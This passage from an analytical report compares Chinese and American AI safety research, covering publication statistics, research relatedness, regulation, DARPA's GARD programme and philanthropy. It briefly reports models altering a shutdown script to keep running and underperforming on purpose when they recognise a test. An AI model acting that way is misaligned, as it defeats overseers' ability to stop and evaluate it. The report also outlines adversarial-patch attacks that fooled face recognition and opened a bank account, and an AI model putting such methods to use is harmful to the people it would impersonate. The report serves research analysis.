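The classifier could also exaggerate the growth. Some of the rules behind it use the year of publication, so a recent article may be more likely to get the safety label than an older one on the same subject. This would raise measured growth in every country, so it shouldn't much affect the comparison between China and the United States.

### Comparing editions of the Almanac

All of these growth figures come from the current edition. Comparing it with earlier ones gives a misleading picture of American decline.

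| Years covered | AI safety articles worldwide | US share | Implied US articles | China's share | Implied Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 12% | 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 12% | 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

The first two rows come from ETO's earlier analysis and its *Still a drop in the bucket*. The American count fell by about 1,700 between the second edition and the third. The third edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, which should have raised the count by roughly 1,000 because American output was growing. ETO must have changed which articles it attributes to the United States or which it counts as safety research.

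ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two changes that could be responsible. ETO rebuilt the way it matches authors to organisations and countries, and says that some counts fell as a result. It also removed Web of Science data, and lost about 7 percent of its articles. Losing 7 percent of 13,500 articles would account for only about 950, so the new matching probably matters more, although ETO doesn't give its effect on AI safety. The fall from 40 to 30 percent also looks doubtful, because the world total rose by 15,000 between those editions but the American count rose by only 1,500, far less than expected for a country with over a third of the field.

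Some of the American decline is real. Within the current edition, American safety output grew more slowly than any other top-ten country's. But comparing the three editions doesn't show the size of the decline, or how AI research as a whole has changed. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gave the United States 36 percent of highly cited AI articles for 2017 to 2022, and China 31 percent. The current shares of 24 and 33 percent may partly reflect the same revisions.

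Mixing editions would also distort the specialisation index. The current American share of adversarial machine learning is 18 percent. Dividing it by the American safety share from the oldest edition gives 0.45, half the correct figure. China's index would barely change, because its safety share is 12 percent in all three editions, so the contrast between the two countries would look twice as large as it is.

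## How existing research strengths steer countries

China's share of adversarial machine learning research is close to its share of all AI research, but its share of AI safety research is only about half as large. An explanation has to cover why Chinese researchers took up attacks and defences early but did little other safety work. One hypothesis is that researchers move into subjects close to those their country already works on. China had many researchers in computer vision and computer security, and work on adversarial examples draws on both. The hypothesis fits the history of the Chinese groups well but the national counts less well.

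### The principle of relatedness

Scholars who study how regions and countries diversify call this pattern the principle of relatedness. *Evaluating the state-of-the-art in mapping research spaces* (2021) applies it to science, where people find it easier to specialise in a field that needs a background similar to their own. For the older, economic version, *Evaluating the principle of relatedness* (2022) quotes Jane Jacobs, who wrote in 1969 that cities grow by "adding new work to old".

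Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, tested the principle on AI. They sorted the content of 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Two topics counted as closely related if the same people wrote on both. To measure this, they listed how much each author had written on each topic and took the cosine of the angle between two topics' lists. A country specialised in a topic if its specialisation index, measured against all AI papers, was above 1. For each topic in which a country did not yet specialise, they calculated

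density = total relatedness to topics the country specialises in ÷ total relatedness to all topics.

Suppose a new topic has a relatedness of 0.6 to object recognition, 0.3 to clustering and 0.1 to machine translation, and none to anything else. A country that specialises only in object recognition has a density of 0.6 for the new topic, while one that specialises only in machine translation has a density of 0.1. The principle predicts that the first country is more likely to specialise in the new topic next.

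Zhou and colleagues compared the 1990s, the 2000s and the years from 2010 to 2021, and found that the prediction held. Topics in which a country went on to specialise had much higher densities than those in which it didn't. Countries were also more likely to start specialising in a topic the more closely it was related to their nearest existing specialisation.

The test is partly circular because Zhou and colleagues drew a single map of relatedness from all three decades. If many vision researchers took up a topic in the 2010s, that alone would make the topic look related to vision, and the test would then use the map to predict that same move. *Evaluating the principle of relatedness* argues more broadly that researchers in this literature choose their measures ad hoc and know little about when and why the pattern appears. For example, two topics may grow together because skills carry over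 between them, or because the same customers want both.

Even where the principle of relatedness holds, it may not produce lasting differences between countries. *The latent structure of global scientific development* (2021) found the pattern across scientific fields, most strongly in low-income countries. Wealthy countries found it easier to develop strengths far from their existing ones. But in the paper's simulations, countries that followed relatedness alone developed more balanced research profiles over time. Relatedness may therefore affect the order in which a country takes up subjects more than its eventual mix of strengths. Chinese safety research has broadened since 2019, which is consistent with this.

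### From computer vision to adversarial examples

Early research on adversarial examples focused on image recognition. Szegedy and Goodfellow's teams worked with photographs and handwritten digits, and Toner and Acharya describe altered photographs as the classic examples in the literature. Vision researchers already had the classifiers and images, and were used to comparing error rates. The two Tsinghua papers on the winning attack and defence of 2017 appeared at CVPR, a leading vision conference.

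Zhou and colleagues found that China already specialised in vision topics in the 2000s, before adversarial examples had a name, so this strength can't be a result of its later work on them. The United States gained its advantage in language topics only in the 2010s. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) reports that vision made up 39 percent of Chinese AI research in 2019, compared with 30 percent worldwide.

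ETO counts 201,008 Chinese vision articles for 2019 to 2024, more than three times the American 62,601. China also has 44 percent of the highly cited vision articles, compared with 20 percent for the United States. American articles lead in quality as measured by average citations, with 45.6 per article compared with 25.2 for Chinese ones, which partly supports the headline of Computer Weekly's *China lags the US in computer vision*.

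Eight of the ten organisations with the most adversarial articles are also among the ten with the most vision articles. This overlap is weak evidence, however, because the largest Chinese universities lead in most of computing.

The vision account does poorly on a harder test, a comparison between countries. If adversarial research simply followed vision research, China would have about 35 percent of adversarial research and the United States 11 percent. The actual shares are 27 and 18 percent. The table shows how many articles each country has on three subjects for every 100 of its AI articles.

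| Country | Computer vision | AI and cybersecurity | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| India | 39 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| United Kingdom | 26 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Germany | 26 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| United States | 24 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Of the five countries, the United States ranks last for vision and first for adversarial machine learning. Britain and Germany have the same figure for vision but differ in adversarial work. There is no sign that countries focused on vision also focus on adversarial work, though a comparison of only five countries could easily miss a real relationship.

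China's strength in vision meant that many people were able to work on adversarial examples, but it doesn't explain why they preferred them to interpretability. Zeiler and Fergus's early interpretability method was also for image classifiers, so a vision researcher could have taken up interpretability as easily as robustness. Yet China was far behind in interpretability by 2020.

### Face recognition as a motive

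One possible reason is that Chinese companies and public bodies were using face recognition in ways that made it worth attacking. In January 2021, RealAI showed how easily an attacker could get past it, in a test described in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021). The team used a photograph of the phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, then printed it and stuck it to a pair of glasses. A tester wearing the glasses unlocked 19 Android phones within 15 minutes. The phones came from the top five Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The twentieth phone tested, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. The team also got past the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

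These results come from RealAI, which sells protection against such attacks, and Kang mentions no outside check. But the company's researchers did publish their methods. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, June 2021) describes a similar attack. The team included staff of RealAI, Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Financial, and cited the use of face recognition in payment, public access and phone unlocking as a reason for the work.

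The team faced a problem familiar from the 2017 competition. A printed patch that fooled its own face-recognition model often failed on other models. The team therefore generated patches with a model trained on real faces, so that each patch resembled human features such as eyes and eyebrows. Different face-recognition systems respond more similarly to these features than to arbitrary patterns, so the new patches fooled other models more often.

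This is good evidence of a motive in one group, but it is less clear how far the motive spread. Computer Weekly quotes an editor's description of an "increasingly saturated market for surveillance applications" in China, which suggests wide deployment. However, Chinese vision research was not unusually focused on surveillance. Acharya and colleagues found that only 6 percent of Chinese vision papers in 2019 dealt with the visual surveillance of people, a category that includes face recognition, compared with 4 percent for the United States and the European Union and 7 to 8 percent for India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

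The research closest to adversarial work in that category is the detection of face spoofing, in which someone tries to trick a recognition system with a mask or a photograph. Chinese researchers wrote nearly half of the 83 papers published on it worldwide in 2019. China published an estimated 980 articles on adversarial machine learning that year, based on the Almanac's growth figures, so few of the researchers who wrote them can have come from spoofing detection.

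Company figures also count against a simple link between vision research and adversarial research. SenseTime, a Chinese company known for face recognition, has 967 vision articles on ETO's count but is not among the top ten companies for adversarial machine learning. This means it has at most 32 adversarial articles, or about 3 for every 100 on vision. Tencent has 8 for every 100, Alibaba 9 and Microsoft 11. Tencent and Alibaba's affiliate Ant run large payment services, so preventing fraud may motivate them more than face recognition does. Alternatively, SenseTime may prefer not to publish the weaknesses of its main product.

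American researchers had already used printed glasses to fool face recognition. *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2016) drew attention to an attack by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues that used frames printed with parts of other people's faces. The widespread use of face recognition in China may have given Chinese groups more reason to develop the attack, but it wasn't needed for someone to think of it.

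### Cybersecurity as a second base

Several of the early Chinese groups came from computer security, so security departments may have contributed as much as vision laboratories. China also leads in security research, though by a smaller margin. ETO counts 47,296 cybersecurity articles from China for 2019 to 2024, compared with 42,997 from India and 35,994 from the United States. The three countries are even closer in research that combines AI and cybersecurity, with 10,367 articles from China, 9,444 from the United States and 9,181 from India.

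Security research shifted towards AI in these years. The number of Chinese cybersecurity articles grew by 40 percent, while the number involving AI grew by 332 percent. If output changed by a constant number of articles each year, AI's share of Chinese cybersecurity research rose from about 10 percent in 2019 to about 31 percent in 2024. On the same assumption, it rose from 17 to 36 percent in the United States and from 9 to 28 percent in India. According to ETO, many of the ten most cited cybersecurity articles from 2017 to 2022 dealt with machine learning, including attacks on it.

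Seven of the ten leading organisations in adversarial machine learning are also in the top ten for cybersecurity. Xidian University, which ETO calls little known in the West, ranks second in the world in cybersecurity articles, seventh in adversarial machine learning and eighth in computer vision. Of the ten leaders in adversarial machine learning, only Peking University is missing from both the cybersecurity and computer vision lists.

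In the table above, research on AI and cybersecurity also matches adversarial research better than vision does. India and the United States have the two highest figures in both columns, and Germany has the lowest in both. Some of this match probably comes from overlap, because a paper on attacking a classifier could count towards both subjects. ETO doesn't publish the overlap, so the comparison can't show that security strength came first.

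Existing strength in security, unlike strength in vision, could explain why researchers chose robustness over interpretability. Security researchers learn to break a system, report how they did it and propose a repair, and a paper on adversarial examples has the same form. Interpretability research, which explains what the inner layers of a network respond to, is a different kind of work. This argument is plausible, but it remains conjecture until someone checks what the Chinese authors had worked on before.

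### Benchmarks, computing and publication incentives

Adversarial research also suits a small university group. Xiao and colleagues, for example, took pairs of face photographs from two public collections. They used 400 pairs of the same person to test whether a patch could hide someone's identity, and 400 pairs of different people to test whether one person could pass as another. The score is the share of pairs on which the attack works. Another group can download the same photographs, try a new method and quickly find out whether it beats the old one.

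Adversarial robustness research also often needs only modest computing power. An attacker can start from a model that someone else has trained and compute only the changes to the input. Adversarial training takes more computation, because the developer must compute new attacks throughout the training, but many laboratories can still do it with small images.

Limited computing power doesn't explain why Chinese researchers preferred robustness to interpretability, because a group short of it could have chosen either. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that interpretability doesn't require the largest models either, and that it suits academic publishing. A clearer difference is that researchers can easily rank two attacks on the same classifier but may disagree about which of two explanations of a network is better.

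The idea that publication incentives favoured robustness is also conjecture. The China Computer Federation recommends a list of AI conferences, from which Zhou and colleagues took 40 of the 41 in their study. If universities reward papers at listed conferences, their staff have reason to choose subjects that produce a clear result before the next deadline. But an interpretability paper at CVPR would count as much as an adversarial one, so these incentives would favour robustness only if adversarial papers are quicker to write or easier to get accepted. Acceptance rates by topic and promotion records from Chinese universities would help settle this.

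Some evidence suggests that researchers gain citations by staying close to their country's strengths. For each paper, Zhou and colleagues averaged the densities of its topics in the country where its authors worked, giving more weight to topics that took up more of the paper. Papers scoring about 0.6 were four times as likely to be among the top 5 percent for citations as papers scoring about 0.1. The link remained after they controlled for team size, foreign and company partners, year and subfield, but they did not control for country. The United States specialises in diverse topics, which tends to raise its densities, so part of the link may come from a general advantage of American papers.

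### Language-model companies in the United States

The leading American developers of language models publish more on human feedback and interpretability than on robustness. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 31 as work on improving human feedback, 19 as interpretability and 10 as robustness, the third largest of 11 categories.

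Commercial interest explains why companies research training on human feedback, which researchers developed as a safety technique but which also makes chatbots more helpful. The robustness figure is probably too low. Delaney and colleagues note that some adversarial research is safer unpublished because it could show attackers how to get past a company's defences, whereas interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish.

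These companies' own papers can raise American totals only a little. Six American companies are among ETO's ten leading corporate publishers on AI safety, if the unnamed one at the top is Google. Together they have 1,331 articles, counting joint papers more than once, or about 11 percent of the American total. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, and the tenth company has 76 articles. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so papers written there count toward Britain's total.

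An indirect effect through universities is more likely. Carnegie Mellon has 646 safety articles, Stanford 445 and Berkeley 412, but none has more than 204 on adversarial machine learning. Tsinghua has 588 safety articles and 384 on adversarial machine learning. Students who hope to work at a language-model company have reason to choose the subjects it hires for, and company partners can help with models and computing. In Zhou and colleagues' study, having a co-author from a company raised a paper's odds of being among the most cited by 34 percent, which would raise a 5 percent chance to about 6.6 percent.

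The influence may also run the other way, since companies recruit where the relevant researchers already are. Germany's case suggests that language research matters even without a cluster of leading companies. Zhou and colleagues found that Germany specialises in language topics, as the United States does. In the Almanac, Germany favours AI safety but not adversarial machine learning.

Chinese safety research changed direction when language models became a business. Alignment was the largest category in Concordia AI's 2024 count of Chinese frontier safety papers, soon after Chinese companies began releasing chatbots. Strength in language models seems to draw researchers towards alignment in both countries, though later in China.

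### India as a test

India's rise helps test the hypothesis because India has similar strengths to China but lacks its particular history, including the early victory at NeurIPS. India is second to China in both vision and cybersecurity research, and first in research on using AI for cyber defence. ETO counts 4,162 Indian articles on AI for cyber defence, compared with 2,852 Chinese and 2,370 American ones, and the Indian number grew by 611 percent between 2019 and 2024. Researchers who train models to detect intruders would naturally ask whether an intruder can fool the model, so a fivefold rise in adversarial articles is what the hypothesis would predict.

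India is a less convincing test because it also moved into subjects further from its existing strengths. Its AI safety articles grew by 1,481 percent, much faster than its adversarial machine learning articles, though much of that difference is due to a very small starting number. If output changed by a constant number of articles each year, safety rose from about 46 articles to about 730 and stayed well below adversarial machine learning throughout. India therefore took up adversarial research first and in greater volume, as China did, but its existing strengths did little to hold back other safety research.

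India also shows that a base of this kind doesn't have to be high quality. About 5 percent of its vision articles are highly cited, half the average for the field, and the same is true of its adversarial articles. Relatedness in these studies measures what researchers work on most, which may not be what they do best.

### The American head start

The main objection is that the United States also had excellent vision researchers. Americans contributed heavily to the founding work on adversarial examples and led in the robustness clusters until at least 2020. If strength in vision leads to robustness research, it should have done so in both countries.

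One reply is that the principle applies to a country's relative strengths. By Zhou and colleagues' measure, the United States specialised in language and robotics, so an American researcher was less likely than a Chinese one to work on vision. This answers part of the objection but makes the early American lead harder to explain, because relative strength would have favoured China from the start. Another reply is that wealthy countries can enter subjects far from their strengths. This may be true, but if the United States can enter any subject, the hypothesis can't be used to predict which ones it will enter.

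The relatedness hypothesis is better read as a claim about who takes up a subject once it exists. The founding papers came from machine learning researchers, mostly at Google, and the subject first spread among people close to them. Chinese researchers joined later, and the vision and security groups were best placed to do so. Read this way, the hypothesis can explain which Chinese institutions entered, why they concentrated on images and faces, and why they reached robustness before alignment.

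China's strength in computer vision does little to explain its lead in the volume of adversarial research. Chinese vision articles grew by 101 percent between 2019 and 2024, about as fast as adversarial articles and somewhat more slowly than AI articles as a whole. Adversarial research grew with the rest of Chinese AI research, and a country that publishes a quarter of the world's AI articles will lead in many subjects without any special reason.

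Authors' earlier papers would test the hypothesis better. If it is right, Chinese researchers who first published on adversarial examples between 2017 and 2020 should have come from vision and security more often than American newcomers did. Zhou and colleagues' collection lists authors and topics up to 2021, so it covers those years, but it includes only AI venues and would miss work published at security conferences.

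## How law, public money and philanthropy steer research

Existing strengths in computer vision and security help explain which Chinese groups took up adversarial examples, but not why Chinese researchers wrote so little on the rest of AI safety. Governments and donors may partly explain this gap, since they can require a kind of research, fund it, or support careers in it. A law or a source of money explains a difference between countries only if it came before the research grew, reached the researchers, and differed between the countries. Robustness research began to grow rapidly worldwide around 2017, Chinese output in it grew fast from 2018, and Chinese papers on frontier AI safety began to multiply in 2023.

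### The GDPR and European interpretability research

Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may have encouraged European work on interpretability, the subtopic in which the EU came a close second to the United States. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. When a computer makes an important decision about someone without human involvement, such as refusing a loan, the GDPR requires the organisation responsible to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble, which isn't binding by itself, also mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a "right to explanation" and how it applied to machine learning. Even the prospect of a legal duty could have prompted research, whichever side was right.

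The timing fits loosely. Interpretability research grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s, but by then Zeiler and Fergus had already published their method for looking inside image classifiers. One of the two interpretability clusters covers extracting decision rules from neural networks, which researchers had been doing since the 1990s.

Whether the law affected researchers is less clear. It imposes duties on organisations that make decisions about people, and most academics don't make such decisions. It could still have influenced them through company partners and grant committees, or by giving them a justification for their work to cite in a paper's introduction.

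The comparison between countries is the weakest part of the case. The United States led in interpretability without any such law, and the EU also came second in reward learning, where the GDPR gave researchers no particular motive. A bloc of more than two dozen mostly wealthy countries might come second in many subjects. If so, the ranking that needs explaining is China's low one. China has since adopted a similar rule. Under its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them. Yet Concordia AI still found interpretability scarce in Chinese frontier safety research in 2024. Concordia left out work on smaller models, so this is an imperfect test, but it doesn't support the idea that such laws produce research quickly.

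Another possible cause is the explainable AI programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA announced the programme in August 2016, a few months after the EU adopted the GDPR, and its teams began work in 2017. It mostly paid American universities and companies, so it could explain part of the American lead. It may also have helped European researchers indirectly by making the subject more prestigious. Or the law and the programme may both have been responses to the spread of neural networks into uses where mistakes have serious consequences, which would have made interpretability attractive even without them.

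Comparing Britain with Canada, Australia and New Zealand would help test whether the GDPR increased interpretability research, because the law applied only in Britain. Toner and Acharya's charts combine the four countries, so they can't show whether British research grew faster. Counting interpretability papers that mention the GDPR would help less, since authors often cite a law to justify work they had already planned.

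### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. The attacks it lists include data poisoning and adversarial examples.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Any effect Article 15 has had on published research therefore came before it applied.

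Researchers could have responded to the AI Act as early as April 2021, when the European Commission proposed it, but there is no sign that it increased European output on adversarial machine learning. Germany's output fell by 13 percent between 2019 and 2024, though it might have fallen further without the Act. British output rose by 23 percent in the same years, although Britain had left the EU.

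Companies will also need technical standards to know what "appropriate" means. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* describes one relevant standard that isn't part of the Act. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published the standard in January 2026, with 13 principles for protecting AI systems against data poisoning, instructions hidden in material that a model reads, and other attacks. Work on meeting such standards may eventually add to European research. It may add to Chinese and American research too, because the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU.

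### DARPA's programme against deception

The United States, unlike Europe, had a large public programme specifically for adversarial robustness. DARPA (2019) created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences worked only against the particular attacks their designers had in mind. The call for proposals came out on 12 February 2019 and closed on 11 April. It described a 48-month programme with three aims: a theory of why learning systems are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests of those defences.

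The call was well informed about the field's weaknesses. It said researchers were growing pessimistic because attacks seemed easier to design than defences. It asked for defences to be tested on large image collections and on either sound or video, and against physical alterations such as stickers on a street sign. To keep the testing independent, teams that built defences could not also run it. The call also said that researchers had rarely considered attacks made without any access to the target. That was a surprising claim, since the 2017 competition that the Tsinghua team won had consisted entirely of such attacks.

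DARPA planned several awards for theory and defences and one for testing. Intel, which led a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the team's share a "four-year, multimillion-dollar" effort. If the other awards were similar, the programme probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

GARD started too late to explain the American lead. American researchers were already well ahead when its call for proposals came out, and robustness research had begun growing rapidly two years earlier. GARD could have helped maintain output afterwards. If it supported 15 teams that each published eight papers a year, that would be 120 papers, about an eighth of the roughly 1,000 a year that the Research Almanac counts for the United States. But American output on adversarial machine learning fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2024, a period that covers nearly all of GARD's planned duration. Either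 the programme had little effect on the number of papers, or something else reduced that number by more than GARD increased it.

The programme may have affected what American researchers published. DARPA paid only for defences and ruled out developing new attacks, so its teams had to rely on published attacks, and American groups developing new ones needed other funding. This would help explain China's higher output if a large share of Chinese papers describe attacks, but the Almanac doesn't separate attack papers from defence papers.

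GARD also helped researchers outside the United States, because DARPA (2021) released the programme's testing platform, datasets and tools for anyone to use, including Chinese laboratories. DARPA transferred the defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office later, in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A programme can therefore succeed by its own standards without raising its country's share of published papers.

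### China's 2017 plan and research grants

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Unlike GARD, the plan came just before the growth in research that it might explain. It aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and covered nearly every branch of AI.

The plan's wording doesn't explain why Chinese researchers chose robustness over interpretability. Its aims for basic theory included learning methods that are both highly interpretable and able to generalise well, which is close to robustness to unfamiliar conditions. But Chinese interpretability research was still far behind three years later.

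The plan is a better explanation for the volume of Chinese research. More money for AI pays for more papers on every branch of it, including attacks and defences. That fits the Almanac, in which China's share of adversarial machine learning research is about the same as its share of all AI research. China's share of AI safety research is much smaller, which the plan can explain only if funders saw little reason to support safety work beyond attacks and defences.

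Public money reached some of the early researchers. The Tsinghua team's paper on the momentum method, for example, acknowledges grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The foundation supports research across the sciences, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that officials wanted work on adversarial examples. Showing that would require finding calls for proposals on the subject from before 2018 and checking whether the winners later published more than similar groups that applied and failed.

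Funding acknowledgements can also mislead readers about which government paid for what. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), a press release from an advocacy group, describes roughly 3,000 papers that two Chinese state-backed laboratories have written with overseas researchers since 2020. Many of the papers list American or British government funding. A Western co-author would normally name their own grant on such a paper, so these acknowledgements don't mean the money went to China.

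### What the Chinese safety framework asks for

Chinese standards documents are much more explicit about robustness than the 2017 plan. The main one is the AI safety framework from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes national standards. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Research institutes and companies helped write it.

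In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), robustness appears in several places:

| Risk | What the framework describes |
|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Poor performance or wrong decisions in complex, changing conditions or under malicious interference |
| Insufficient interpretability | Outputs that are hard to predict or trace, so that faults are hard to correct |
| Injection attacks | Adversarial examples, malicious instructions in the input, altered model weights and backdoors |
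| Data poisoning | Corrupted training data, or tampering with the documents, web pages or memory that a deployed system uses |
| Faulty perception in robots and other physical systems | Adversarial examples, sensor interference and false signals, but also blocked views and sudden changes in light |
| Unexpected behaviour | Taking permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities or refusing instructions |

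The entry on weak robustness covers both deliberate attacks and unfamiliar conditions. TC260 attributes the problem partly to neural networks being nonlinear, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the networks being too close to linear. TC260's wording suggests that the document is a guide to risks rather than a research programme.

The framework doesn't favour robustness over interpretability either. Its short list of algorithmic risks includes both, with interpretability first, so researchers could find official approval for work on either.

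The framework also came too late to explain the growth in Chinese robustness research. TC260 published the first edition on 9 September 2024 (DLA Piper, *China releases AI safety governance framework*, 2024), less than four months before the end of the period the Almanac covers. The second edition followed in September 2025. By then, researchers in China had published thousands of articles on adversarial machine learning, and the country's annual output of AI safety articles had more than quadrupled since 2019.

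Research may well have influenced the standards. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, according to ChinaTalk. The third edition includes recent experimental findings, such as models that altered a shutdown script to keep working or deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test.

Future editions could have more effect on research, because officials want testing that doesn't yet exist. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre says that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Chinese researchers have published many papers on the first two over the years, but evidently that wasn't enough by itself to make checks routine. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies,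 describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks, which would create paid work for people who know how to attack models.

Chinese rules on agents are moving in the same direction. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that three Chinese government bodies told developers in a May 2026 policy to protect agents against data poisoning and algorithm manipulation, and to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety. These measures could increase robustness research from 2026 onwards, but researchers and companies were already responding to problems with agents such as OpenClaw.

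### Filing rules for chatbots

The Chinese rules that best match a rise in safety research are older and concern the content of chatbots' answers. A company must file with the CAC before it launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the requirements, which include a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories. The model must also answer or refuse test questions correctly without refusing too many ordinary ones. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, and a market has grown around them, from online sellers who help with the paperwork to specialised testing firms.

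In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the approval process. He says companies now spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content.

Content rules give companies a reason to care about robustness, since a jailbreak in China may extract material that is politically forbidden as well as dangerous. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as Concordia's monthly count of frontier safety papers more than doubled between 2023 and early 2024. The rules also applied to the companies that build language models, and the United States had no similar rules. This explanation comes closest to passing the three tests of all the legal causes considered here.

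The rules are still only a partial explanation. Over the same period, ChatGPT gave researchers everywhere a reason to study jailbreaks. A company can also meet much of the requirement with keyword filters and prepared questions, neither of which requires new research. The rules also can't explain Chinese work on altered images, which began years before them.

### Western donors and safety careers

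Charitable donors have supported kinds of safety research that governments and companies were slow to fund. The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which ran a fellowship for doctoral students in AI and published a list of example research topics for it. Smaller programmes let people try safety research for a few months. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, for example, is based on research done during a seasonal fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

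Open Philanthropy's list also affected the statistics, because Toner and Acharya used it, along with other overviews, to choose their three subtopics and their keywords. A Western donor's idea of AI safety therefore helped determine what counted as AI safety in the comparison between countries. Researchers who had never applied to such donors had less reason to use the expected terms. The keywords probably missed little Chinese robustness research, though, since every list included adversarial examples.

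In October 2026, Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk that the lack of comparable donor funding is the main obstacle to AI safety work in China. He had met many people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full-time but found few openings beyond poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs. In San Francisco, Washington or London, a graduate can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading AI company yet thinks important. Corvino estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and he predicts well over $1 billion the following year. Both figures are his own, and the wide range shows that the estimate is rough.

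Two Chinese laws from 2016 are central to Corvino's case. One of them, the Charity Law, requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Corvino quotes its fourth article, which places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) dates that wording to a 2023 amendment, so the wording can't have discouraged donors before then, although the supervision could have.

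The Overseas NGO Law may matter more. It requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, under police oversight. According to EconoTimes, money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits once got 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad, but within a few years of the law were getting that share from domestic sources. A foreign donor who wanted to fund independent safety research in Beijing would therefore need an arrangement that the authorities accept.

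Domestic donors haven't filled the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, whereas individuals gave 67 percent of the American one. Companies have to consider how a gift will look to officials and customers, so they are less free than individuals to back an unusual cause out of personal conviction.

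However, about 10 percent of Chinese donations in 2023, or roughly $2 billion, went to scientific research. That is at least three times Corvino's highest estimate for Western giving to AI safety. A small part of it would pay for a substantial AI safety field, so funding depends more on who allocates the money and what they are allowed to support than on the total amount.

### What philanthropy can explain

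The laws came before the growth in safety research and differ sharply from American ones, but it is harder to show that they affected the number of papers. Of the 28 leading groups in Concordia AI's July 2026 report, 20 were at universities, according to EconoTimes. University staff have salaries and can apply for state grants, and neither law stops a professor from switching from adversarial examples to interpretability. Researchers at universities such as Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Berkeley also write many of the American papers.

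Chinese frontier safety research has also grown without much philanthropy. Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up nearly 60 percent from about 36 in June 2025, though single months can be unusual. As EconoTimes points out, the published figures don't show how much money independent groups receive, so Corvino's claim that they have "basically no money" is based on experience rather than measurement.

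Comparisons with other countries give only mixed support to the argument that philanthropy drives national output. Britain doesn't specialise in AI safety, even though London is one of the places where Corvino says safety careers are well paid, while Germany does. India specialises in AI safety even less than China does, although no ruling party there has a legal right to lead charitable work. But India restricts foreign donations, so its case doesn't clearly count against the argument.

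Philanthropy probably influences which questions researchers ask more than how many papers they write. State-backed institutions employ people to meet existing needs, and Corvino notes that none of the largest Chinese ones works mainly on safety. Even China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is a network of people with jobs elsewhere. State-backed institutions can do important work on known problems, including attacks, backdoors and unreliable systems, but they are less likely to fund research that still sounds like science fiction, as much of alignment did in 2019. That would help explain why China began working on alignment later than on robustness, but not the gap in interpretability, since that field never sounded strange.

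### Different views of AI risk

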